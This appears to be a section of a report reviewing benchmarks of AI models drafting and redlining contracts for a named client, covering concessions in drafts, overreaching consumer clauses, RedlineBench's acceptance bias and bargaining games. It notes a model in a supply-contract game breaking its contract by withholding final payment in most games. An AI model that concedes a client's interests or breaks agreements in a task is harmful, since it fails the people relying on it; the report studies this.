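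Steering range and side lean can be calculated from the published private-law averages. Positive numbers here favor the plaintiff:

| Judge and content | Plaintiff's lawyer | Respondent's lawyer | No role | Steering range | Side lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, facts | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek, facts | −0.019 | −0.044 | −0.040 | 0.025 | −0.032 |
| GPT-4o, reasons | −0.035 | −0.041 | −0.110 | 0.006 | −0.038 |
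| DeepSeek, reasons | −0.049 | −0.025 | −0.094 | −0.024 | −0.037 |

Both judges' scores showed the choice of facts moving slightly toward the client. But the ranges were only about two percentage points, and the scores varied by about that much or more across the study's scoring variants. On the choice of legal reasons, one judge's scores showed almost no movement and the other's showed movement away from the client. The choice of facts leaned toward the plaintiff in GPT-4o's scores and toward the respondent in DeepSeek's. A tester who had used only one judge would have confidently reported a lean and might have had its direction wrong.

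Three annotators with Swiss legal training also read the summaries of ten cases. They mostly judged that the lawyers' versions favored the assigned client, though the pattern was weaker in private law, where agreement among the annotators was only fair (kappa 0.28). They may have noticed differences in framing that a count of included points misses.

The study can't measure a softening gap because its human comparison was a set of neutral summaries from a Swiss law blog, which don't show how far a lawyer would have slanted the same summaries for a client. Summaries also leave less room for advocacy than contracts do, because someone summarizing a decision can only select from what the court decided, while a contract drafter can ask for new terms.

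## What tests of contract drafting have found

Published tests of contract drafting mostly grade whether a clause is accurate, complete and valid. Few score which party the clause helps, perhaps because lawyers have no agreed standard to score against. In Stanford Law School's podcast *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, one speaker says even academics disagree about which risks a good contract should address and how it should shift them. The evidence on softening therefore comes mainly from reviewers' comments and lists of common errors. Two studies offer such evidence. One found both concessions and overreach in its AI drafts, and the other found overreach, mostly in consumer contracts.

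### Thirteen AI tools and a group of lawyers

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, the comparison of AI tools with in-house lawyers cited earlier, is the more useful of the two studies because it includes human drafts of the same clauses. Anna Guo and four colleagues wrote it, and LegalBenchmarks.ai published it in September 2025. According to LawSites, practicing lawyers from various industries contributed the 30 tasks, which ranged from basic clauses to complex commercial arrangements. Seven of the 13 tools were products for lawyers, such as August and GC AI. The other six were general products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the free version of Copilot. The in-house lawyers had ten years' experience on average.

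Guo and colleagues assessed 450 drafts. If each of the 13 tools completed all 30 tasks, they would have produced 390 drafts, and the other 60 would be lawyers' drafts, two per task.

A draft passed as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. A jury of models graded the drafts first against criteria set in advance. According to Label Studio, whose annotation software the researchers used, the models handled the clear cases, while people decided the disputed ones and spot-checked others. This saves expert time, but it could hide softening. If every model on the jury grades a mutual indemnity as good drafting, there is no dispute, and a person sees the draft only if it is spot-checked.

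The tools passed 57% of the time and the lawyers 56.7%. Individual tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best lawyer passed 70%. If that lawyer answered all 30 tasks, Gemini passed only one more, 22 to 21. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 56–86% for Gemini and 52–83% for the lawyer, so the study can't show which of them drafts more reliably.

The pass rates cannot show softening either. In one task, only a human lawyer copied the company details in full from a screenshot, and every AI draft gave incomplete or wrong ones. Errors like that lower a pass rate without helping either party. A mild clause could still pass if its facts were accurate and its terms valid.

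A second score, out of 9, rated usefulness based on clarity, helpfulness and suitable length. The lawyers averaged 7.53, and August, the top tool, averaged 8.13. This score doesn't measure how much a draft favors the client either, because a client-favorable clause and a mutual one can be equally clear and long.

The lawyers spent nearly 13 minutes on each task. More than 40% of their drafts failed, so a tester would have to correct many of them before using them as a reference.

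### Concessions in a licensee's draft

The study's evidence on softening comes from its reviewers, who knew the instructions and faulted some AI drafts for containing terms that helped the other side.

The clearest example is Task 37 (the numbering runs past the 30 tasks in the study), which called for a license clause favoring the licensee, the party that receives permission to use something. One AI draft had the licensee acknowledge that it was taking the licensed material "as is". Another draft limited the licensee's right to sublicense, or pass its permission on to someone else.

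Both terms are unrequested concessions. An "as is" acknowledgment usually gives up warranties that the law would otherwise imply. A sublicensing limit might prevent the licensee from letting a subsidiary or an outside contractor use the material. Licensors often ask for terms like these, and the licensee might have agreed to them eventually, but including them in its own first draft would concede them before the licensor had asked.

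Asking for a "licensee-friendly" clause is similar to "make it favorable to us", the middle of the three instruction strengths described earlier. The example therefore doesn't show whether asking for the strongest clause the law allows would have removed the concessions.

Guo and colleagues say the human lawyers made no such concessions, and LawSites lists this among the lawyers' clear advantages. For Task 37 alone, this is weak evidence of a difference. If the two clauses described above were the only concessions in the 13 AI drafts, two lawyers who conceded at the same rate would still both produce drafts without concessions about 72% of the time.

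The claim is stronger evidence if it covers all 60 of the lawyers' drafts. Even then, finding no concessions in 60 independent drafts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. That limit would be higher because only the tasks that named a side could produce this kind of concession.

### Drafts that were too aggressive

Guo and colleagues also found that some AI drafts were too aggressive, and this finding deserves as much weight as the concessions. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a tool's drafts are three points too mild on five tasks and three points too strong on five others, its average softening gap is zero, even though every draft missed the requested strength. Testers can show these misses by also reporting their average size, regardless of direction.

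Whether an aggressive or mild draft is a mistake depends on the instruction. If a client asks for the strongest possible terms, an aggressive draft follows the instruction, even if a reviewer expects the other side to object.

The study shows that some AI tools in 2025 added concessions to a draft even though the request said which side to favor. It gives no rate for this fault or for overreach, so it can't show which was more common. It also can't show whether the same tools would have softened a draft for the licensor. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for legal work updated in November, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

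### Grading a clause by its worst defect

Narayanan and Singh collected far more clauses but had no human drafts to compare them with. They tested four small, inexpensive models: GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their prompts combined 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can fail, and three kinds of deal (business to business, business to consumer, and business to government).

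Those combinations make 2,244 prompts, so four models answering each one once would produce 8,976 clauses. Qwen failed to produce some of them. The results table adds up to 8,869 clauses, which matches the paper's conclusion and the published percentages, but the text of the results gives 8,956.

Each clause received a severity score from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, among them legal soundness, completeness, regulatory compliance and the allocation of risk. A 1 means ready for use, and a 5 means void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation. The final grade is the worst of the scores:

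R<sub>final</sub>(x) = max<sub>d ∈ D</sub> s<sub>d</sub>(x)

Here x is the clause, D is the set of qualities together with some indicators of critical failure, and s<sub>d</sub>(x) is the severity score on quality d. A clause that scores 1 on eight qualities and 4 on the allocation of risk has an average score of 1.3 but a final grade of 4.

This rule prevents good grammar from offsetting a ruinous liability clause. But it has a serious limitation for measuring softening, because a severity score doesn't show whether a clause is too harsh or too soft. A clause too harsh to enforce and a clause that gives away the client's main protection could both get a 4. A tester using the rule to measure softening would need to record the worst defect for each party separately.

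Taking the worst score also magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose that on each of the nine qualities, a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a flawless clause a 4. About 37% of flawless clauses would then get a final grade of 4. Averaging over thousands of clauses doesn't remove this error, because a mistakenly low score on one quality can't cancel a mistakenly high score on another.

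GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite graded the clauses. Each model scored the clause, then ranked the others' assessments without knowing which model had written them, and the top-ranked assessment set the grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite therefore graded its own drafts too, though this doesn't seem to have helped it much. People reviewed about 10% of the clauses, with priority given to severe and exceptional cases, which would rarely include a competent clause that had been made mutual without comment.

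| Model | Ready for use (grade 1) | Problematic or worse (grades 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Across all the models, 36.3% of the clauses scored 3, meaning ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% scored 4. Only seven clauses scored 5.

Narayanan and Singh describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as "conservative", which is easy to misread as evidence of softening. They mean that its wording was stable and general. Their example is a provider's promise of "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer information, which may omit any security standard or duty to report a breach, and such vague wording usually favors the provider.

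They also call some of Gemini's clauses "legally soft". In their example, the customer agrees that the provider isn't responsible for "any losses arising from service usage". A court might refuse to enforce such a clause, but its wording contains no concession to the customer.

### Consumer contracts that went too far

The four models did worst on consumer contracts, where 19.0% of clauses were ready for use and 27.2% got a 4. For contracts between businesses, the figures were 21.0% and 22.0%, and for government contracts they were 31.9% and 19.3%.

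Narayanan and Singh attribute the consumer results mainly to clauses that shifted too much risk to the customer. The clauses disclaimed too much, let the company change the terms on its own and gave consumers weak remedies. The study's examples of problematic wording include "User waives all legal claims permanently" and "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances".

For a company that wanted a usable consumer contract, a clause that excludes all liability is too strong, which is the opposite of softening. A court may strike it out, and the company could then have less protection than a narrower clause would have given it. Such a clause would get the worst grade under Lippi and colleagues' grading scheme for online terms.

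But the study doesn't show how the models respond when someone asks for a draft in their favor. Narayanan and Singh print none of their prompts and report no instruction to favor a side. The prompts may well have described the parties, since the rubric checks whether a clause fits the parties' roles, but describing a company and its customers isn't the same as asking for terms that favor the company. The results are closer to evidence about what models write by default, like drafts from a controlled test when the request doesn't name a side to favor.

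These results are limited even as evidence of how models draft by default. Each prompt targeted a particular kind of failure, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.2, which may produce less varied drafts than users see.

The rubric was also much better suited to detecting overreach than softening. Its test for the allocation of risk is whether a clause is "commercially plausible and legally defensible". A waiver of every legal claim fails on both counts, but a clause that offers consumers a full refund and a long warranty passes even if the company wanted to offer neither. So the study could have found excessive risk transfer while missing a large amount of softening in the same drafts.

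The study also cites "Customer agrees to indemnify Provider for claims arising from use" as imbalanced drafting, although a vendor may want that protection.

Verdicts about enforceability are also less certain than the grades make them look, because Narayanan and Singh didn't tie the study to one country's law. The same disclaimer may be void against a consumer in Germany and partly valid in Texas. These results, too, describe older models, and the Vals AI leaderboard now includes newer ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

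### Harvey's requests for client-favorable drafts

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has published a benchmark in which some tasks require a draft that favors a named client. The first release, described in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), had 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, a model receives a short instruction and a set of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work. Experts wrote the pass-or-fail criteria, and a draft must pass all of them for the task to count as complete. In June 2026, the same researchers announced 500 more tasks on contracts in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*. Some of these require a first draft.

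In *Draft Vendor Agreement First Version*, one of the public tasks, a model fills in a customer's standard template for buying from a vendor. It must keep "the customer-favorable posture" without adding terms that go beyond or conflict with the signed term sheet. The rubric has 88 criteria.

This instruction rules out both softening the template's protections and adding demands the parties never agreed to. But the template already favors the customer, so a model could do well here by leaving its wording alone, even if it would soften a clause it wrote from scratch.

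*Draft Ai Vendor Agreement First Version* has a harder instruction, requiring the draft to be "customer-protective throughout". The documents include a memo on the client's attitude to risk, and the model must add comments flagging any provision it had to adapt substantially. A second task with the same title has the same instruction for another deal, with 18 documents instead of eight, including a memo on the client's negotiating position.

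Those memos could give testers a clearer standard than the instruction "make it favorable to us." If a memo specifies the lowest liability cap the client will accept from a vendor, a tester can compare the draft with that figure without needing a lawyer's draft to show what the client wanted. The required comments would also help testers distinguish changes the model disclosed from those it made silently.

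These three tasks are all written from the customer's side, so they can't show whether a model favors customers or vendors. Testing for that would require matching requests from vendors, with templates and memos that favor the vendor as strongly as the originals favor the customer.

### What the benchmark scores can show

Models have improved quickly on Harvey's benchmark, but its scores don't separate one kind of mistake from another. In May 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of tasks. Grupen and colleagues noted that it did notably better on drafting than on other tasks, which they linked to its habit of checking and revising its own work. By November 19, Gemini 4 Argon was completing 27.08% of tasks in Vals AI's version of the test, though the tasks and software had changed since the May results.

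Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses different judges and gives no credit for a task if the draft contains a serious invented fact. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%. Both leaderboards use a private set of 120 tasks from general legal practice, but their scores aren't comparable. Neither publishes a favorability score.

A low completion rate doesn't show that a model often softens terms. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Vals AI's test, so most of its incomplete tasks were probably close to passing. On a task with 88 criteria, a draft that failed only because it weakened the customer's indemnity would meet 98.9% of the criteria, and so would one that failed only because of a wrong date.

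On the contracting tasks, Harvey reports that further training raised the completion rate of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, by 2 percentage points. It describes this as a 20% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 10% to 12%. Harvey credits its gains on the benchmark to more detailed answers and better citations. A completion rate can't show whether the drafts also became more or less favorable to the clients.

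The individual criteria could be more informative than either total. A tester could run the public first-draft tasks and count failures only on the criteria that check a protection for the client. Someone would still have to read each failed draft, because a missing indemnity, a weakened one and one with the wrong company name could all fail the same criterion.

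## What tests of redlining and negotiation have found

Answering a redline differs from writing a first draft because the model starts with text that the other side wrote for its own benefit. Any of that text the model leaves unchanged stays in the contract as a concession.

Suppose the vendor in the earlier scoring example sends the customer its lawyer's draft, which scores +6. The customer returns it with four edits, which raise the liability cap from three months' fees to 24, add unusually broad carve-outs, delete the customer's indemnity and give the customer control of every defense. Each edit turns a +1 into a −1, so the contract now scores −2. The vendor's lawyer might accept the last edit and reverse the other three, which would raise the score to +4. A model that changed nothing would leave the score at −2, resulting in a softening gap of six points.

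Refusing every edit would also be a mistake. Grupen and colleagues describe a task from Harvey's contracting benchmark in which a heavily negotiated services agreement comes back with new edits. The model should accept the general indemnity caps, on which the parties have converged, and keep negotiating the credits owed for poor service. It should reject a right to terminate over a single bad month and refer the question of governing law to a person. These decisions require the earlier versions, the emails that record past concessions, and the client's playbook (a list of the positions the client will accept).

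In an early test, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), lawyers and two legal AI tools answered 20 redlining questions. Most of the questions asked them to amend one clause in a specified way, so they didn't have to decide which position to defend. The lawyers passed 79.7% of the 69 checks and Vincent AI passed 53.6%. Harvey's score is 65.0% in the results table and 59.4% in the text. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals 41 of 69 checks and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

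One question did use a redlined contract, a license agreement whose only change was a new indemnity from the licensor. Vincent AI failed to identify which text was new, and Harvey listed changes that nobody had made.

### How RedlineBench works

RedlineBench is the most detailed test of how models handle the other side's edits. The law firm Crosby and micro1, a company that supplies expert data for training AI, released it in June 2026. It simulates three deals in which AgentCo, a young software company, sells an AI-powered HR product to a much larger customer. Each negotiation has four turns, alternating between the parties.

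| Deal | Starting document | Turns 1 and 3 | Turns 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot | Customer's software template | AgentCo | Customer (LargeCo) |
| 2. Pilot | AgentCo's software template | Customer (LargeCo) | AgentCo |
| 3. Full deployment, about ten times larger | Customer's general services agreement | AgentCo | Customer (GiantCo) |

In the third deal, AgentCo has to adapt an agreement that wasn't written for software. Its instructions call the contract a must-win and tell it to avoid excessive redlining.

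The model edits a Word document using its own side's playbook and a brief on the deal, but it doesn't have the other side's playbook. On turn 1 it receives a clean template, and on each later turn it receives the redline an attorney produced on the previous turn. The model therefore never negotiates from a position weakened by its own earlier concessions, so the results apply to separate turns rather than a whole negotiation.

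The attorneys who negotiated the deals also wrote the grading criteria, based on the decisions they considered most important. Several attorneys worked on each deal, so the standard doesn't depend on one person's preferences. About a third of the criteria check whether a redline follows the client's business instructions, and a quarter check legal correctness. The rest cover negotiation quality, predicting what the other side will accept, and moving the deal toward signature. Three models grade each criterion as pass or fail, and the majority decides. The report doesn't name these models or state how often they agreed with the attorneys.

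A redline can fail on negotiation quality by conceding too easily or by pushing too hard, so the total score can't measure softening. Some of the detailed results come closer to measuring it.

### Scores by turn and by side

| Model | Overall | For AgentCo | For the customer | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 48.2% | 52.9% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
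| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 43.2% | 51.3% | 22.6% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 43.0% | 47.3% | 21.9% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 40.3% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% |

These are averages of three runs, except that Claude Fable 5 had only one because Crosby and micro1 lost access to it.

The benchmark has no attorney score, so a model's score of 50% doesn't show that it is half as good as an attorney. One attorney's redline would probably fail some of the criteria that another attorney wrote for the same turn. Grading attorneys against each other's criteria would show how much of the shortfall is ordinary disagreement among attorneys.

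All four models did worst on turn 1, where they had to decide what to change in a clean template rather than respond to edits. The attorneys agreed most about what to change on this turn. In the third deal, several of them independently singled out the clause limiting liability. If a vendor asks for protection and the model overlooks that clause in the customer's template, the effect is the same as accepting it. But micro1 doesn't separate missed issues from badly written edits, so the low scores don't show how often this happened.

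The models also scored 4.3 to 8.4 points lower when they acted for AgentCo. In its report, micro1 attributes this to the harder commercial judgments that a vendor with little leverage has to make. But most of the difference could come from the order of the turns, because AgentCo moves first in two of the three deals and the first turn is by far the hardest. The vendor's role doesn't explain the low first-turn scores, because turn 3 has the same mix of sides and every model scored above 50% there.

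The published turn scores allow a rough check. If GPT-5.5 had done equally well for both sides on every turn, it would still have averaged about 48.5% for AgentCo and 52.7% for the customer. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Actual gap between the sides | Gap expected from turn order alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.1 points | 6.2 points |
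| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.4 points | 6.6 points |

The vendor's role could explain at most two points of the gap. The gap measures how well the models served each client, not which party their edits favored, so it doesn't show that they lean toward one side.

### Acceptance bias

All four models scored above 80% on the criteria about moving the deal toward signature, far higher than on most other criteria. They scored this high because many of these criteria only required the model to keep an edit that the attorney would have kept.

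In micro1's test, models showed acceptance bias, a tendency to accept the other side's changes whether or not they should. Depending on the model and turn, they passed 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting one.

The most extreme result came from Claude Opus 4.8 on the second turn of the third deal. It passed 98% of the "accept" criteria and 6.6% of the "reject" criteria. If failing a "reject" criterion means leaving the edit in place, the rates per 100 edits are:

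| What the attorneys wanted | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the edit | 98 | 2 |
| Reject the edit | 93.4 | 6.6 |

The model was only 4.6 percentage points less likely to accept an edit it should have refused than one it should have accepted, so it barely distinguished between them. A script that accepted every edit would be right on 100% of the edits it should accept and 0% of those it should refuse.

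A single pass rate can hide this because it depends on how many criteria call for acceptance. The same model would pass about 80% of criteria overall if eight in ten called for acceptance, but about 25% if only two in ten did. Benchmark developers should therefore publish separate pass rates for criteria that call for acceptance and those that don't.

The two rates also help to distinguish poor judgment from a general readiness to agree. A standard measure of the ability to tell two kinds of case apart is

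d′ = z(A) − z(R),

where A is the acceptance rate for edits that the model should accept, R is the acceptance rate for edits that it should reject, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 2.05 − 1.51 = 0.55. A model with the same ability but no tendency to agree would accept about 61% of the edits it should accept and 39% of those it should reject. So the model's judgment was weak on this turn, and its readiness to agree made the result much worse. The estimate is rough because both acceptance rates are close to 100%.

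The third deal is a poor test of a model's natural behavior because AgentCo had instructions to win the contract. micro1 attributes the larger gap in that deal to those instructions, but they applied to AgentCo, and the second turn presumably belonged to GiantCo. Unless GiantCo's brief also encouraged agreement, the model was giving way to a small supplier that badly needed the contract.

The first two deals are better evidence because neither side had instructions to agree. The models still passed no more than half of the "reject" criteria in those deals. Some of those criteria are debatable, since the attorneys agreed less about what mattered on later turns. The pass rates also don't measure whether refusing an edit would have left the client better off.

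### Agreement or oversight?

A model can pass an "accept" criterion without reading the edit, because it only has to leave the text unchanged. A model that appears to agree with an edit may therefore have missed the issue rather than preferred balanced terms.

The differences between models fit that explanation. GPT-5.5 had the smallest acceptance gap and the best score on turn 1, where there was nothing to accept. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap and the worst score on that turn. It also made the fewest edits. Four models are too few to settle the matter, however, and the number of edits is misleading on its own:

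| Editor | Edits per task | Edits per changed paragraph | Average length of an edit | Edits that replace 30% or more of a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 29.5 | 3.10 | 101 characters | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0 | 1.11 | 510 characters | 81.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.6 | 1.20 | 318 characters | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1 | 1.06 | 518 characters | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | 1.06 | 464 characters | 68.2% |

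The attorneys edited about 3,000 characters per task, Claude Opus 4.8 about 5,000 and GPT-5.5 almost 14,000, estimated by multiplying the number of edits by their average length. Claude Opus 4.8 and the attorneys each changed about ten paragraphs. Although the models rewrote more text, they often missed what the attorneys cared about.

Long replacements also make concessions harder to see. If an attorney changes "twelve" to "three" in a liability cap, the redline shows one changed word. If a model replaces the whole clause, the client has to compare two paragraphs to find out whether an exception has disappeared.

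A tester could find out whether a model agreed to an edit or overlooked it by asking for a decision and a reason for every edit. Harvey's task does something similar by also requiring the model to write an internal list of the issues that are closed, open or in need of escalation. If an edit is missing from the list, the model probably overlooked it, but if the edit is listed as acceptable, the model considered it and agreed.

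Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) mentions that the AI tools tended to get stuck on their initial positions, while lawyers found new ways to resolve a dispute. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to conflict with it, because a model that can't devise a compromise can only accept the other side's wording or repeat its own.

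### Commercial interests and newer models

Both organizations behind RedlineBench benefit from its conclusion that models still lack an attorney's judgment. Crosby sells AI-assisted contract work for fixed fees and employs lawyers to supply that judgment. Artificial Lawyer reports that Crosby has raised over $85 million, is building its own negotiating agents, and will fund two research fellows with OpenAI, whose model came first in the test. The RedlineBench report recommends training models on better examples of prioritizing issues and pushing back, which is the kind of data micro1 can supply. These interests are a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

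Newer models have replaced all four that Crosby and micro1 tested, and there appear to be no published RedlineBench scores for the current leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The only newer result comes from Harvey, which also sells legal AI. It reports that the model it trained from Kimi K3 substantially outperforms the original on the benchmark. A higher total score could come from spotting more issues on turn 1, so it wouldn't show that the model had become better at refusing edits.

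### One lease, four kinds of client

In 2025, Carly Snell, a law student, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gives different negotiating advice for different kinds of clients. Snell published the experiment in 2026 in *Artificial Incompetence*.

Snell wrote 30 relatively neutral provisions of a commercial lease with help from Claude. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to help a client lease space for a business. The client was an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit. For each provision, the model had to give a single number from 0 (acceptable as written) to 100 (the client should renegotiate).

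A chat model may give a different number each time, so Snell used the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible answers. The score is the average of the five most likely answers, weighted by probability:

score = Σ(p<sub>i</sub> × r<sub>i</sub>) / Σp<sub>i</sub>

Here r<sub>i</sub> is an answer and p<sub>i</sub> is its probability. For an individual client and the provision that describes the premises, the model had a 78.6% chance of answering 25, an 11.2% chance of answering 50, a 7.0% chance of answering 75, and small chances of answering 20 or 85. Dividing the sum of the five weighted answers (31.095) by the sum of their probabilities (0.9798) gives a score of 31.7.

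Snell then subtracted the individual's score from each organization's score on the same provision. A positive difference means that the model recommended renegotiation more strongly to the organization:

| Client compared with an individual | Average difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small private corporation | +3.98 | −5.82 | +39.28 |
| Large public corporation | +2.99 | −8.42 | +22.68 |
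| Nonprofit | +3.71 | −5.36 | +29.43 |

The average differences are small on a 100-point scale, and a few provisions account for much of them. Without its highest value, the small corporation's average would fall from 3.98 to about 2.8. All three comparisons also use the same scores for the individual, so if those scores were unusually low, perhaps because of the wording of "individual", all three differences would be larger.

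Snell reports no significance test, explaining that the model's output changes each time the code runs. But that variation is a reason to repeat the runs and measure it. An ordinary paired test on the 30 differences for each type of organization would also have shown whether an average difference of 3 or 4 points is large relative to the variation between provisions.

Even a statistically clear difference would not be evidence of softening as defined here, because Snell never asked for a strong position that the advice could fall short of, and the model never wrote a clause. There is also no lawyer's answer to show how strongly each provision needed renegotiation, so the individual's lower score might be too low, or the organizations' scores might be too high.

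All four clients were also tenants, so the experiment can show whether a model treats one kind of tenant differently from another, but not whether it favors landlords or tenants. To test for softening, a tester could have each of Snell's four clients ask for the same tenant-favorable edits and compare the model's edits with a lawyer's.

Many of the provisions also have blanks where the rent, deposit or notice period should be, and a tenant can't sensibly decide whether to renegotiate a missing number. Some favor the landlord by making the tenant indemnify it against any claim arising from the tenant's use of the premises, while the landlord covers only its own negligence or willful misconduct.

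### What bargaining games add

Studies of simulated bargaining have also found models that bargain weakly for their assigned side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested a car-buying game with ten terms. They gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, which it could have used to charge more for what the buyer valued most. When the seller had this list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is ideal, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained from the information. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no increase in price in return.

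Results from bargaining games about price alone transfer poorly to contract clauses. In *LLM Rationalis*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People settled at about $230,000, while two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum. The same model played both parties, so what it lost as seller it gained as buyer. In a price game, each dollar is worth the same to both sides, and it is easy to see who gained. But a carve-out in a contract can hurt a vendor far more or far less than it helps the customer, and its effect depends on the rest of the contract.

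Negotiation games with several terms are closer to contracts, but their scoring may reward balanced deals. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on deals that covered price and other terms, such as delivery and returns. The models nearly always reached a deal, but the best scored only 42.3 out of 100. The main part of that score multiplies the buyer's gain by the seller's, so it is highest when the two gains are equal and zero when an agent wins everything for its own client.

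*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real contracts. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiated supply contracts in ordinary language, and 15.1% of the time they accepted deals that left them worse off than if they had walked away. These deals were concentrated in cases where prices and losses were hard to predict, which suggests poor forecasting more than a habit of giving way. The models were not accommodating once a contract was in place. When GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer facing a supplier that kept its promises, it broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after the goods had arrived.

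## Finding out why a draft came out milder, and whether that hurts the client

A softening gap shows that a model's draft favors the client less than a lawyer's does, but not why. In the scoring example, the model's draft for the vendor fell three points short because it capped both parties' liability, kept the usual carve-outs and included only a narrow indemnity from the customer. All three terms match the neutral form. The model would have written them if it was copying common contract wording, had been trained to be even-handed, or assumed the vendor wanted to sign quickly. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to change the request, the deal or the model in a way that would alter the draft only if one particular explanation were true.

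### The pull of common contract text

Models learn to write contracts from existing ones, so a model may choose a term because it is the most common. In LegalSifter's *AI Contract Drafting* (2025), the drafting specialist Ken Adams criticizes a confidentiality agreement from ChatGPT that began with "WHEREAS" and "NOW, THEREFORE", which he took as a sign of copying. But these phrases favor neither party, so the example is evidence only about style.

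In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested whether language models could infer the substance of a missing contract clause. They took 119 commercial agreements from US securities filings, mostly from 2026, and hid one important clause in each. Six models read the rest of the contract and a short scenario, then chose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. The models chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

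Arbel and Hoffman then had a model classify each hidden clause by whether it matched the usual market or legal default. The six models were right 93.6% of the time on clauses that matched and 59.8% on clauses that didn't. Arbel and Hoffman call this evidence suggestive because experts might classify some clauses differently. The percentages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses departed from the default and accounted for nearly 60% of the errors.

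All six models missed the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a default. One was a license that let the licensee sublicense to anyone without the licensor's consent. In Guo and colleagues' study, an AI draft that was supposed to favor the licensee limited the right to sublicense. This is only one term, but it is the kind of concession that drafting from common contract text would produce.

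However, the models' tendency to choose the usual term was far from total. A model that always chose it would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses, so these models must have used the rest of the contract.

Predicting a term is also a different task from choosing one on instruction. Twelve months' fees is the most common liability cap, so anyone predicting the cap in an unknown contract should answer twelve months. A vendor who asks for the strongest possible cap wants one of the rare low ones. A model that predicts caps very well might still write three months when told to, so the 59.8% figure isn't a rate of softening.

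The pull could be stronger or weaker in drafting than in prediction. The models in the experiment had nearly a whole signed contract, including clauses that suggested which party had more leverage. A one-line request for an indemnity lacks those clues but includes an instruction, which the prediction task did not.

Lawyers also drift toward usual terms. In a smaller experiment by Arbel and Hoffman, the parties to a bottle manufacturing contract had tied payment to forecasts. Most of the lawyers who misjudged the contract assumed a common arrangement in which the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders. If the lawyers who write the reference drafts also drift this way, the softening gap will understate how mild the model's draft is.

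To separate common text from a preference for balance, a tester can use terms whose usual version isn't balanced:

| Client's request | Draft if common text is the cause | Draft if a preference for balance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of an AI vendor wants its own liability capped and the vendor's uncapped | Only the vendor's liability has a cap | Both parties' liability has a cap |
| A vendor wants to give no infringement indemnity | Only the vendor gives one | Both parties give one |
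| A customer wants to stop the vendor from training models on its data | The vendor may train on aggregated data without identifying details | The vendor may train only if the customer consents |

In every row, common text leaves the client worse off than a balanced term would. A tester can also request a term that is milder than usual, such as a new vendor's offer to cap its liability at thirty-six months' fees to reassure customers. If the model writes twelve months, common text is the more likely cause, because caution about harming the customer would not lead it to lower the cap.

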